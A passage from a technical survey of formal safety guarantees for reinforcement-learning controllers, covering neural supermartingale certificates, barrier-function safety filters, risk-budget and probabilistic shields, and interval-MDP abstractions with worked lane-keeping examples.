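A guarantee of 90% allows one trip in ten to fail, which is far too many for most safety-critical uses. Higher thresholds are hard because a RASM has to rise from at most 1 in initial states to at least $1/(1-p)$ in unsafe ones. If these sets are 0.5 apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least 18 for $p=0.9$, 198 for $p=0.99$ and about 2 million for $p=0.999999$. The margin $\tau K$ grows in proportion, so higher thresholds need a finer grid.

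Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the logarithm of a RASM instead. It has to climb only from 0 to $\log\frac1{1-p}$, which is 13.8 for $p=0.999999$, so in the same example its Lipschitz constant need only be about 28. The expected decrease becomes

$$\log\mathbb E\big[e^{V(x')}\big]\le V(x)-\varepsilon.$$

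If $V$ satisfies the new conditions, $e^V$ is an ordinary RASM, so the guarantee is unchanged. The grid check improves because moving from a grid point to a nearby state multiplies $e^V$ by at most $e^{\tau K}$, so the error is small wherever $e^V$ is small. The older check adds the same worst-case error everywhere.

One of their examples has $p=0.9999$, $K=20$ and $\tau=0.001$. At a point where $V=5$, $e^V\approx148.4$, and the new check requires the expected next value of $e^V$ to be below 145.5. The old check, which uses the Lipschitz constant of $e^V$ itself, requires that value to be below −51.6, which is impossible because $e^V$ is positive. To match the new check, the old one would need a grid more than 60 times finer along each axis.

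They also compute tighter bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants. The usual bound multiplies together the largest possible amplification of each layer, even when the neuron with the largest amplification has little effect on the output. For a small network in the paper, this gives 10. Weighting each neuron by its influence on later layers lowers the bound to 6. Also using the fact that common activation functions are partly linear lowers it to 4, the exact Lipschitz constant of this network.

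Finally, their verifier refines the grid only where the check fails, which can reduce the number of points needed. In the car example, the earlier certificate $10x^4$, capped at 10, with $u=0$, has $L_V=40$. Each step halves differences in position, so $K=40\,(1/2+1)=60$. At the edge of the target, 0.45 metres from the centre, $V$ falls by only 0.077 on average, so a uniform grid needs $\tau$ below $0.077/60\approx 0.0013$, or about 430 points. Near the edge of the lane, $V$ falls by more than 8, so the points there can be about 100 times further apart. A grid that adapts to the local decrease needs only about 50 points.

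With all these changes, Badings and colleagues proved reach-avoid probabilities of 99.9999% on four tasks with two state variables, in 42 to 175 seconds on average. Within half an hour, their own implementation of the earlier method reached at most 99.9% on one of these tasks and 80% on two others, and it failed on the fourth. On two tasks with three state variables, they proved 99.9999% and 99.99%, each in under ten minutes. On a task with four state variables, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs.

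The experiments also included policies from four other learning algorithms, which did nothing to keep Lipschitz constants low. Most of these policies passed verification at 99.9999%, but neither of the two settings for the certificate's loss worked for every combination of task and policy. Training a policy for longer on its reward tended to slow verification slightly.

### Chains of policies

A single policy may not be enough for a long task, such as crossing a building room by room. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) splits such a task into a graph of reach-avoid problems and trains a policy and a RASM for each edge it needs. Each policy must work from every state in which the previous one can finish. The success probabilities then multiply, so six policies that are each guaranteed to succeed with a probability of at least 90% give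 a guarantee of only 53% for the whole task.

The paper therefore derives a tighter bound from the same kind of certificate. Where $V$ is at most $1/(1-p)$, a fixed decrease is also a decrease by at least some fixed fraction, so there is a $\gamma<1$ with $\mathbb E[V(x')\mid x]\le\gamma V(x)$ outside the target. This makes $V(x_t)/\gamma^t$ a supermartingale until the system reaches the target. If the system needs at least $N$ steps to get from an initial state to an unsafe one, the supermartingale must reach at least $\frac{1}{1-p}\gamma^{-N}$ by the time it arrives. By Ville's inequality, the probability of reaching an unsafe state before the target is then at most $(1-p)\gamma^N$, instead of $1-p$.

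In a simulated building with nine rooms, this bound raises guarantees from 90% to 91.8%, from 99% to 99.87%, and from 99.9% to 99.999%. For six policies, improving each guarantee from 99% to 99.87% raises the combined guarantee from 94.1% to 99.2%. The bound requires a limit on how far the system can move in one step, so it does not apply to the car with normally distributed gusts.

### Continuous time

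Physical systems do not move in steps. A discrete-time certificate does not cover what happens between two steps, and a discrete-time model only approximates the motion anyway. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, work directly with stochastic differential equations. For a single state variable with drift $f$ and noise strength $g$, they replace the expected change in one step with the expected rate of change

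$$\mathcal GV(x)=f(x)V'(x)+\tfrac12\,g(x)^2\,V''(x).$$

The second term appears because noise raises the average of a function that curves upwards. For a continuous-time car with $f=-ax$, constant $g=\sigma$ and $V=x^2$, the rate is $-2ax^2+\sigma^2$, so $V$ falls on average only outside a small region around the centre, as it did in discrete time. In continuous time, certificates must be twice differentiable, which rules out some common network designs.

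Neustroev and colleagues certified policies they were given for two systems with two state variables each, a pendulum and a noisy process that spirals towards the origin. For each system, they guaranteed a 90% probability of reaching the target safely. Each verification took 15 to 21 seconds on average on a laptop, and the loop needed about three verifications for the pendulum and eleven for the other system.

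The paper also reports a 90% probability of staying in the target forever, which cannot be right for the pendulum. The paper's theory assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, but the pendulum's noise has constant strength and eventually pushes it out of any bounded target, just as the gusts eventually push the car out of its lane. The guarantee of reaching the target does not depend on that assumption.

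In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) combine the learner and the verifier. They divide the state space into cells and use interval bounds to compute the worst possible violation in each. The loss is the sum of these violations, so a loss of zero proves the certificate. The policy can be trained on the same loss. Their program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily.

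With this method they trained policies with 95% guarantees for two systems with two state variables, in about five minutes each. A chaotic system with three variables took almost four hours, and a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft, also with three, took almost 23 hours. Certifying a system without training a policy went further:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
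| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

The systems in this table all have the same simple form, and all the guarantees are again for 95%. The method of Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory at three variables. If the last increase in the table were repeated, six variables would take about five weeks.

For ten variables, Kong and colleagues no longer tried to cover the whole state space. They sampled a million states and adjusted the last layer of the certificate to satisfy the conditions at all of them, which took about 94 seconds. With confidence $1-10^{-9}$, a randomly sampled state then violates the conditions with probability at most 0.00013. This does not yet guarantee safety, because even such rare violations may invalidate the certificate. Ordinary training was not enough even for the sampled states, since every pretrained certificate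 violated some condition in at least one of them before the adjustment.

Some methods still use polynomials. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) formulates the joint search for a policy and a certificate as a convex problem, covering nonlinear systems and both finite and infinite horizons.

### Objections and replies

Dimension is the most serious obstacle. A drone has twelve state variables for its position, orientation and velocities, and a grid with 200 points per axis would have about $4\cdot10^{27}$ points. A model can leave out some variables, as the tilt-rotor model does with sideways motion, if somebody shows that they do not matter. Supporters can argue that safety often depends on only a few variables. Better certificates and local refinement have made two-dimensional proofs fast and five-dimensional ones possible, but all these methods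 still slow down sharply with each added variable. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), an overview of the field by some of its researchers, describes the need for scalable methods as acute.

Critics also point out that the proof needs a known model, including the noise distribution. A certificate can tolerate some error in the dynamics. If the real next state is always within $\delta$ of the predicted one, the expected value of $V$ changes by at most $L_V\delta$, so the verifier can add this amount to its margin. With $L_V=5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the extra margin is 0.05. This only helps if someone can justify $\delta$, and a larger margin again requires a finer grid or a better certificate.

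The approach offers no protection during training, because no policy is certified until the loop succeeds. This is harmless in a simulator, which is always available because the method requires a model. It is a limitation for a robot that has to learn while operating in the real world.

The proof also applies to only one policy, and changing that policy can invalidate it. If the new policy's actions differ from the old ones by at most $\delta$ in every state, the expected value of $V$ changes by at most $L_VL_f\delta$. If $V$ falls by at least 0.05 wherever the certificate requires it to fall, and $L_V=5$ and $L_f=1$ as before, the old certificate is still valid for any $\delta$ below 0.01. After a larger change, the loop can start from the old certificate, and one verification took Badings and colleagues about 20 seconds on a typical task. This is fast enough for a policy that developers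 update weekly, but an agent that adjusts its policy after every step would need a guarantee that does not depend on the policy.

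## Shielding any policy with a bound on future risk

A learning agent goes through thousands of policies, most of them bad, so a shield applies the safety guarantee to each action rather than to the policy. If the shield allows only actions that preserve a bound on future risk, it protects an untrained network as well as a trained one.

Because the proof does not involve the agent's network, the network can be any size, and developers can retrain or replace it without repeating the verification. The analysis can also ignore rewards and any part of the environment that does not affect safety. However, the shield must run correctly and on time for as long as the agent does.

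### A barrier as a rule for actions

The barrier condition for a fixed policy becomes a rule for actions once the action can vary. In state $x$, the shield allows $u$ if

$$\mathbb E[B(x')\mid x,u]\le B(x)+c.$$

For the car with $B=x^2$ and $c=0.0625$, the left side is $(x/2+u)^2+0.0625$, so the rule reduces to $|x/2+u|\le|x|$. This means the car's expected next position can be no further from the centre than its current position. At $x=0.4$ the rule allows any $u$ between −0.6 and 0.2, and at $x=0$ it allows only $u=0$.

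The bound from the barrier theorem now holds for every policy that obeys the rule. The inequality holds for each allowed action, so it also holds on average when the agent picks among them at random, even if its choice depends on the past. Over four steps from the centre, the risk is at most $4\cdot0.0625=0.25$, even if the agent changes its policy after the second step.

The rule forbids some actions that carry little immediate risk. At the centre, $u=0.2$ would leave only a 0.07% chance of leaving the lane in the next step, but the shield forbids it because $x^2$ is already at its minimum of 0. Raising $c$ to 0.1 would allow corrections of up to 0.19 there, but the ten-step bound would then be 1, which guarantees nothing. With $B=x^4$ and $c=9/640$, the rule allows corrections of up to 0.078 at the centre, and the ten-step bound falls from 0.625 to 0.141. At $x=0.4$, however, the allowed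 range shrinks to between −0.45 and 0.05. The choice of barrier therefore affects which corrections are allowed in each state, as well as how tight the bound is.

### Filters that choose the nearest allowed action

Control engineers usually write the same idea with the sign reversed, using a function $h$ that is nonnegative exactly on the safe states and measures the remaining margin. In continuous time, $h$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action keeps $h$ from falling faster than a rate that shrinks with the margin, such as $\alpha h(x)$ for a constant $\alpha>0$. At the edge of the safe set the permitted rate of fall is zero, so a system that takes such actions cannot leave the set.

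A safety filter built on $h$ takes the action that an ordinary controller proposes, $u_{\text{nom}}$, and replaces it with the nearest action that respects this limit:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x).$$

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states this problem for systems whose motion depends linearly on the action, so the constraint is linear in $u$. If the limits on the action are also linear, the filter solves a quadratic program, which a computer can do many times per second.

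*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) replaces the rate of change with the difference between two steps, which gives the discrete-time condition $h(x')\ge\lambda h(x)$ for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. After $k$ steps the margin is still at least $\lambda^k h(x_0)$, so it never becomes negative. For the car without gusts, with $h=1-x^2$ and $\lambda=0.75$, the margin at $x=0.4$ is 0.84 and must be at least 0.63 after the next step, which limits $u$ to at most 0.408. The filter therefore passes on a proposed action of 0.3 but replaces 0.7 with 0.408. In discrete time the set of allowed actions may be nonconvex and even have gaps, so finding the nearest allowed action can be much harder than solving a quadratic program.

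With gusts, that correction of 0.408 would give the car about a 6% chance of leaving its lane immediately. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* therefore imposes the condition on the expected margin. It also warns against using the margin at the expected next position instead, because by Jensen's inequality this overestimates the expected margin where $h$ curves downwards. For the car, the overestimate is exactly the variance of the gusts, 0.0625.

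If $h$ is at most 1 and its expected next value is at least $\lambda h(x)$, the paper's theorem bounds the risk within $K$ steps by $1-\lambda^K h(x_0)$. With $\lambda=15/16$, the allowed range at $x=0.4$ is between −0.59 and 0.19, only slightly narrower than under the plain rule, but the ten-step bound from the centre drops from 0.625 to 0.476. The earlier calculation gave 0.476 for $u=0$, and this bound now holds for every policy that the filter corrects.

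Choosing the nearest safe action can prevent the system from completing its task. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind a round pillar. At the pillar's edge, the filter removes the part of the motion that points at the pillar, which is all of it, and the robot stops. A nudge to the side would free this robot. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that filters can also create stable stopping points, to which the system returns after a nudge, even if the original controller would have reached the goal from everywhere. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) adds limit cycles and unbounded trajectories as possible side effects. A filter guarantees safety but not that the system will reach its goal, whereas a RASM covers both.

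### Splitting a risk budget

The plain rule applies to each step separately, so an agent cannot use earlier caution to offset the risk of a worthwhile manoeuvre later. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this for finite MDPs by extending the state with a number $q$, the risk budget, which starts at the tolerated risk $p$.

Let $\beta$ be an inductive upper bound on the least possible risk. In state $s$ with budget $q$, the agent picks an action $a$ and also a budget $q'(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to

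$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,q'(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

The average of the new budgets over possible next states may not exceed the old budget, and no state may receive less than its bound. If the agent randomises, the average is also taken over its actions. The agent must fix all the new budgets before the next state is sampled.

On the icy ramp, the least risks are 0 at the dock, 1/2 on the ramp and 1 in the pit. Suppose the robot starts on the ramp with a budget of 0.6 and steers. It reaches the pit with probability 1/3 and must reserve a budget of 1 for that case, which leaves $0.6-1/3\approx0.267$. The dock needs no budget, so the remainder can all go to the case in which the robot is still on the ramp. This case also has probability 1/3, so the budget there can rise to 0.8. The robot may then coast with probability 0.6 and otherwise steer for good, since $0.6\cdot1+0.4\cdot0.5=0.8$.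 Alternatively, it can coast with probability 0.2 on the first step and never after that. Both plans have a total risk of exactly 0.6.

An allowed choice always exists, because the agent can take the action that minimises the average of $\beta$ and set every new budget to $\beta(s')$. The average new budget is then $(\mathcal B\beta)(s)\le\beta(s)\le q$, where the first inequality requires the bound to be inductive.

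To prove safety, let $q_t$ be the budget at time $t$, frozen once the system becomes unsafe. The budget never rises on average, so it is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at $p$. In an unsafe state $\beta=1$, so the budget there is 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching such a state is at most $p$. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the same result by induction. For every $n$, the risk within $n$ steps is at most the current budget, because the risk within $n+1$ steps is an average of $n$-step risks, each at most the budget of its state.

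The guarantee applies to each episode rather than to training as a whole. With $p=0.01$, an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes may violate the specification about ten times on average without breaking the guarantee. If every violation destroys a robot, $p$ has to be set according to the number of episodes.

A shield could achieve safety by allowing very few actions, so the second theorem, which concerns reward, is as important as the first. If $\beta$ is the exact least risk, the best policy in the system with budgets earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original MDP, even when policies that depend on the past are included. This holds because any safe policy's true future risk can serve as its budget in each state. The true risk now is the average of the true risks one step later, so splitting the budget among the next states in this way is always allowed. If $\beta$ is approximate,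 the reward approaches the optimum as $\beta$ approaches the least risk, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below $p$.

The experiments used PPO inside the shield on tasks that ranged from 81 to more than 100,000 states. In Pac-Man, the largest, the computation of $\beta$ could leave out the coins, because they don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. The shielded agent reached almost the maximum reward in all four grid worlds. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in the two tasks where it had to cross a bridge over lava. The unshielded agent learned to walk straight through the dangerous area, so its faster learning doesn't count heavily against the shield.

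Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated some experiments with a tolerated risk of 0.5 to test whether the standard constrained methods had struggled only because the limits were so strict. On two of the easier tasks, constrained policy optimization found the best policy, though far more slowly than the shielded agent. The Lagrangian version of PPO did not converge on those tasks, and neither method converged within a million steps on the harder grid worlds.

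*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the budget to nested specifications. One example requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent never enters a state from which its chance of staying safe forever is below 0.6. Such a state might be one where a human should take over. The agent keeps a separate number for each probability in the formula. To keep a neural network within the rules, the program blends each choice the network proposes with a known safe choice, using as much of the safe one as necessary. The method satisfied the specification throughout training on four tasks, again including a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states. Other variants of the budget shield handle unknown transition probabilities or work without a model.

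### A budget for the car

The car has infinitely many states, so the following calculation only illustrates the rule and is not an application of the finite-state theorems. With $n$ steps left, $\beta_n(x)=x^2+n/16$ is an upper bound on the least risk. Suppose the car is at the centre with four steps to go and a budget of 0.4. After a correction $u$, the average of the smallest permissible budgets is

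$$\mathbb E[\beta_3(x')]=u^2+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac3{16}=u^2+0.25.$$

This must be at most 0.4, so the shield allows $|u|\le\sqrt{0.15}\approx0.387$. The plain rule allowed only $u=0$ here and guaranteed a risk of at most 0.25, which left 0.15 of the tolerated risk unused.

An agent that uses the full 0.387 has no spare budget afterwards. Each new budget then equals the bound, so the condition for the next step is $|x/2+u|\le|x|$, which is the plain rule again. An agent that stays with $u=0$ can carry the spare 0.15 forward. If a gust moves it to $x=0.1$, its budget is $0.01+0.1875+0.15=0.3475$, and it may choose any $u$ between −0.45 and 0.35.

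Even this is far stricter than necessary, because $x^2$ greatly overstates the risk, and a shield leaves more of the tolerance unused when its bound is looser. With the exact least risk in place of $\beta_n$, the same tolerance of 0.4 would allow a first correction of up to about 0.94, after which the car has a 40% chance of immediately leaving its lane.

The safety proof carries over to continuous states with an integral in place of the sum, as long as the new budgets form a measurable function. Other parts are harder to extend. A best action may not exist, so the bound needs some slack. The agent would also have to choose a budget for each of infinitely many next positions. Adding the same spare amount everywhere, as in the example, avoids this but may exclude the best policy. The proof that the reward approaches the optimum uses the smallest spare budget among finitely many reachable combinations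 of state and budget. With infinitely many combinations, that amount may be zero.

### Making sure that some action remains

A shield needs an allowed action in every state the system can reach. The unsteered car satisfies the plain rule everywhere, since $|x/2|\le|x|$, so $u=0$ is always allowed. A car that drifts outwards, with $x'=2x+u$, no gusts and corrections limited to half a metre, can reach states with no allowed action. If the shield only requires the next position to be inside the lane, it allows $u=-0.5$ at $x=0.7$, which takes the car to 0.9. From there, even the largest correction takes the car to 1.3, outside the lane. The shield must therefore keep the car within $|x|\le0.5$, since 0.5 is the largest distance at which the car can still hold its position.

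In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) call a shield proper if, in every situation, it can return an action that satisfies the requirements. The corresponding property of the requirements is realizability, meaning that for every input from the environment, some output meets them. It is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that such an output exist for at least one input.

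Kim and colleagues write the requirements in a version of temporal logic that includes real numbers, and a program checks realizability before deployment. No algorithm can decide realizability in general, because formulas that refer to earlier values can require unlimited memory. They avoid this problem by assuming deterministic dynamics, so that the present state and action determine the relevant next values. One can then rewrite the formula without references to earlier values, and the check always terminates.

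The main test is a wheeled robot that crosses an unknown area using 23 distance readings. Some requirements prevent collisions, such as a ban on turning right when certain readings are too low. Others prevent endless loops by forbidding the robot from repeating a recent action in the same place. To compare continuous values, the shield sorts actions into a grid of cells. The table shows how many of 500 test episodes reached a state with no allowed action, before any check for realizability.

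| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

In the bottom right entry, no episode failed, yet the check found the requirements unrealizable. A memory of 100 steps can hold all 30 action cells in the same place, leaving no action available. None of the 500 tests produced this case, but an agent under some unusual pressure might.

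With a realizable set of requirements, the shield reduced the collision rates of four trained agents from 1–4% to zero. A fifth agent, which had no access to the distance readings, collided in 78% of its runs without a shield. The collision rules alone cut this to zero, but the agent then oscillated in front of obstacles until time ran out, and its success rate was 40%. Adding the rules against loops raised the success rate to 47%, and choosing the nearest safe action raised it to 69%. About 1% of these runs still ended in a collision, because obstacles can fit between the sensor's beams. In a second task, where four agents had to cross each other's paths, the shield removed all collisions and raised success rates from 53–66% to 93–97%. A Lagrangian version of PPO, tested on the robot for comparison, collided in 5–9% of runs.

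Requirements can pass the realizability check without capturing what their writer intended. Kim and colleagues introduce their notation with a point that moves along a line by $x'=x+a$ and should never go below zero. Their simplified rule requires $a\ge-1$ when $x<1$. Some action always satisfies this, but at $x=0.5$ the rule permits $a=-0.9$, which moves the point to −0.4. The check may also reject requirements that would work in practice, because it includes states that a shielded agent can never reach.

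When gusts are normally distributed, no action is certain to keep the car in its lane, so the requirement has to be an inequality about expected values or budgets. Proving that every state has an action that satisfies it requires checking the whole state space. A shield can evaluate individual actions one state at a time while it runs, but this check must be done beforehand, and in high dimensions it takes as much computation as verifying a neural certificate.

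Some probabilistic shields skip such a check and use a fallback. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the earlier rule, which limits the lowest achievable risk after each action. When no action meets the threshold, it allows the action that comes closest and any that are nearly as good. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar fallback. The fallback ensures that the agent always has an allowed action, but neither the fallback nor the rule bounds the total risk.

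### Limits on relative risk

The older probabilistic shield of Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, never runs out of actions either, because it compares them with each other. Let $r(a)$ be the least possible risk after action $a$. For a chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta\cdot r(a)\le\min_{a'}r(a').$$

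The shield allows only the safest actions when $\delta=1$ and every action when $\delta=0$. When $\delta=0.5$, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest available risk. The limit is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and an absolute threshold would forbid them all, even if one were much safer than the rest. The shield is a lookup table, and its user can change $\delta$ during operation. Jansen and colleagues reported fewer violations and much faster learning on Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse.

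The relative limit does not bound the total risk. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two it can take a harmless action or one that causes an accident with probability 0.1, and in the third it faces a risk of 0.1 whatever it does. The minimum risk from each state is therefore 0.1. The risky action in the first state raises it to $0.1+0.9\cdot0.1=0.19$, less than double, so a shield with $\delta=0.5$ allows it. The same calculation allows the risky action in the second state. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 0.271. If the specification permits a risk of 0.2, only one risky action is acceptable, but the shield allows the second because it does not account for the risk already taken. With twenty such choices instead of two, the shield would still allow every risky action, and an agent that took them all would have a total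 risk of 0.89.

Another weakness of the multiplicative form is that it becomes as strict as a classical shield when the safest action has no risk, because $\delta\cdot r(a)\le0$ then holds only for risk-free actions, whatever the value of $\delta>0$. Heck and colleagues found this on all their benchmarks, so they also tested an additive version, which allows an action if its risk exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed amount.

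### How much freedom a safe shield can leave

Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that a shield cannot, in general, be both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a safe policy. In their two-room example, with a coin flip and a threshold of 0.5, the specification concerns both rooms but the shield observes only one. They describe two ways to make up for the missing information with an assumption.

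Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk taken. Each choice adds the amount by which it raised the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The shield intervenes when the total exceeds the difference between the threshold and the lowest achievable risk at the start. The fatal action adds $0.5\cdot1=0.5$ in either room, which is exactly the permitted amount, so the shield allows it in both. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but here it allows a policy with risk 1.

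The pessimistic shield is always safe but often very strict, because it uses the worst case for everything it has not observed. It adds up how much the agent's choices have lowered the greatest possible risk, and it permits a choice only if the total is large enough to bring that risk below the threshold. The fatal action does not lower the greatest possible risk in either room, so the shield blocks it in both.

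The optimistic and pessimistic shields give different results in the example with optional risks, where the threshold is 0.2. Suppose the agent takes the first risk with probability 0.5. The optimistic shield lets it proceed because its total risk is 0.145 if it is careful afterwards. The pessimistic shield does not, because the total is 0.2305 if it takes the second risk too.

Saturated shields lie between the two. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed one more policy. The two-room example has one such shield for every $r$ between 0 and 1, which allows the fatal action with probability at most $r$ in the first room and at most $1-r$ in the second. None of these shields is better than the others, since each allows some safe policies that the rest forbid. Heck and colleagues proved that saturated shields exist for every finite MDP.

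This family also shows how the budget shield can preserve the optimal policy despite the theorem. Before the coin flip, the agent must divide its budget between the two rooms, in shares that add up to at most 1. A share of $r$ for the first room allows exactly the choices of the saturated shield with that $r$. The split therefore gives the shield advance information about what the agent might do in the other room, information that the shields in Heck and colleagues' framework never receive. However, the agent must learn to split the budget well. If a finished policy outputs only actions, someone must choose the split for it, and the shield will then interfere with some safe policies.

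To build a shield for such policies, Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's earlier choices. They add each choice, along with the history that led to it, if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the threshold. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one. The order of the log determines which saturated shield it approaches, because an unimportant choice added early can block a valuable one later.

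The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it could change during an episode, it could add the fatal action when the agent was in the first room in one run, and when the agent was in the second room in another. Each of the two resulting shields would be safe, but the agent's overall behaviour would be fatal in both rooms.

The experiments covered a slippery corridor, a battery-powered device that serves requests, and two drone delivery tasks. The table lists the resulting risk and the share of the agent's choices allowed under the additive relative-risk shield and the shield built from a log. The agents were trained only for reward, and the tolerated risk was 0.2. The classical shield kept the risk at zero in every task.

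| Task | States | Risk without a shield | Classical: allowed | Additive: risk, allowed | From a log: risk, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 12.5% | 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Battery | 797 | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Drone | 1,859 | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone task | 87,000 | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

In the battery task and the smaller drone task, the additive shield never intervened and the agent exceeded the limit. In the large drone task, it gave the agent more freedom than the safe shield did, at lower risk. A heuristic can work very well when its parameter suits the task, but without a separate analysis its user can't tell whether it does. The pessimistic shield was nearly as strict as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive one.

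Shields that grew during operation allowed almost as much as those built from a log, 73% against 74% in the large drone task. Shields that remembered the history usually allowed more than those that did not. A version without the history allowed only 16% in the drone task, though it allowed slightly more than the version with it in the battery task. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. In most cases, 40,000 logged steps were enough to come close to the final permissiveness. All of these figures are for finite models with known transition probabilities, in which computing the least risk took less than a second.

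## Reducing the continuous problem to a finite model

If a model is finite and its probabilities are known, a computer can calculate the lowest achievable risk from each state and derive a shield from these values. A finite abstraction extends this approach to continuous systems by dividing the state space into cells, treating each cell as one state of a finite model, and carrying the resulting guarantee back to the original system.

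This approach can use mature, general algorithms for finite models. They handle any temporal-logic specification without requiring a guess at the shape of a barrier function, and the resulting shield is a table of allowed actions for each cell. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* also proves that the risk bound converges to the true least risk as the cells shrink, if the safe set is a bounded box and the transition probabilities are Lipschitz. Barrier functions with a constant growth limit have no such convergence theorem.

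### From cells to intervals of probability

We can divide the car's lane into an inner band, up to half a metre from the centre, and an outer band, from there to the edge. The two sides of the lane are mirror images, so each band can include both.

Suppose the car is in the outer band and does not steer. Its expected next position is then between 0.25 and 0.5 metres from the centre. From 0.25 metres, it takes a gust of three standard deviations to push the car out of the lane, which has probability 0.00135. From 0.5 metres, two standard deviations are enough, and the probability is 0.0228. The finite model therefore stores an interval instead of a single probability:

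| From | To the inner band | To the outer band | Out of the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner band | 0.840–0.954 | 0.045–0.159 | 0.00006–0.00135 |
| Outer band | 0.500–0.840 | 0.159–0.477 | 0.00135–0.0228 |

This is an interval MDP, the most common kind of robust MDP. In a robust MDP, we know only a set that contains each transition distribution. Here, that set consists of the distributions whose probabilities lie within the intervals.

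The model keeps each interval instead of replacing it with an average over the band, because the right average depends on where in the band the car usually is, which depends on the policy and on earlier gusts. A shield has to work for every policy, so its guarantee must hold even if the probabilities take their worst permitted values at every step. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise treats the uncertainty as an opponent in a game.

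Finding the worst values is easy. With one step left, the risk is at most 0.00135 in the inner band and 0.0228 in the outer band. With two steps left, start in the outer band and give each outcome its minimum probability. This leaves 0.34 to distribute, which goes to the most dangerous outcomes first, up to their maximums. The car then leaves the lane with probability 0.0228, stays in the outer band with probability 0.477 and returns to the inner band with probability 0.5. The two-step risk is at most

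$$0.0228+0.477\cdot0.0228+0.5\cdot0.00135\approx0.034.$$

After ten such updates, the bound for any start in the inner band is 0.055. This is lower than the bound of 0.078 from the best power of $x$, which held only for a start at the exact centre. Halving the width of the bands lowers the bound to 0.015 for starts within 25 centimetres of the centre. The true risk from the centre is below 0.005.

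Actions are easy to add to the finite model. If the car in the outer band steers 0.25 metres towards the centre, its expected next position is within 0.25 metres of the centre, so it has the same intervals as an unsteered car in the inner band. With this action available, the ten-step bound for the two bands falls from 0.055 to 0.013.

The bound also holds for the real car because the risk estimates define a barrier function. Suppose $\beta$ assigns a risk estimate to each cell and does not increase under the worst-case update. Let $V(x)$ be the estimate for the cell that contains $x$. Wherever the car is in its cell, its true transition probabilities lie within the intervals, so the expected next value of $V$ is at most the worst-case average, which is at most $V(x)$. The barrier theorem therefore applies to the car. The same argument works for a finite horizon, with a separate estimate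 for each number of remaining steps.

Probability intervals can be too pessimistic, because the worst case may combine the highest probabilities of two outcomes even if no single position has both. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) therefore uses a richer class of finite models and reports tighter bounds.

### How the error and the number of cells grow

An older method represents each cell by a single point and bounds the resulting error separately. The tool *FAUST²* (2014) takes a time horizon and a maximum error, then builds a Markov chain precise enough to stay within that error. If the error in one step is at most $E$, the error over $N$ steps is at most $EN$.

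The car's position can be divided into 200 cells, each one centimetre wide and represented by its midpoint. The true position is at most half a centimetre from the midpoint, which changes the probability of any event in the next step by at most 0.004. These errors can add up, so the calculated risk is accurate to within 0.04 over ten steps but only to within 0.4 over 100 steps. Keeping the same total error bound over twice as many steps requires cells half as wide, which means 64 times as many cells in six dimensions.

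Interval models avoid this separate error term, but they also need small cells. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* compares the methods on a random walk with normally distributed steps of standard deviation 0.1. The walk starts within 0.25 of the origin and should stay within 1 of it for ten steps. The table lists the proved lower bounds on the probability that it does.

| Method | Proved probability of staying safe |
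|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 0.828 |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 12 or 16 | 0.839 |
| Neural network barrier | 0.802 |
| 20 cells | 0.751 |
| 100 cells | 0.975 |
| True probability | 0.988 |

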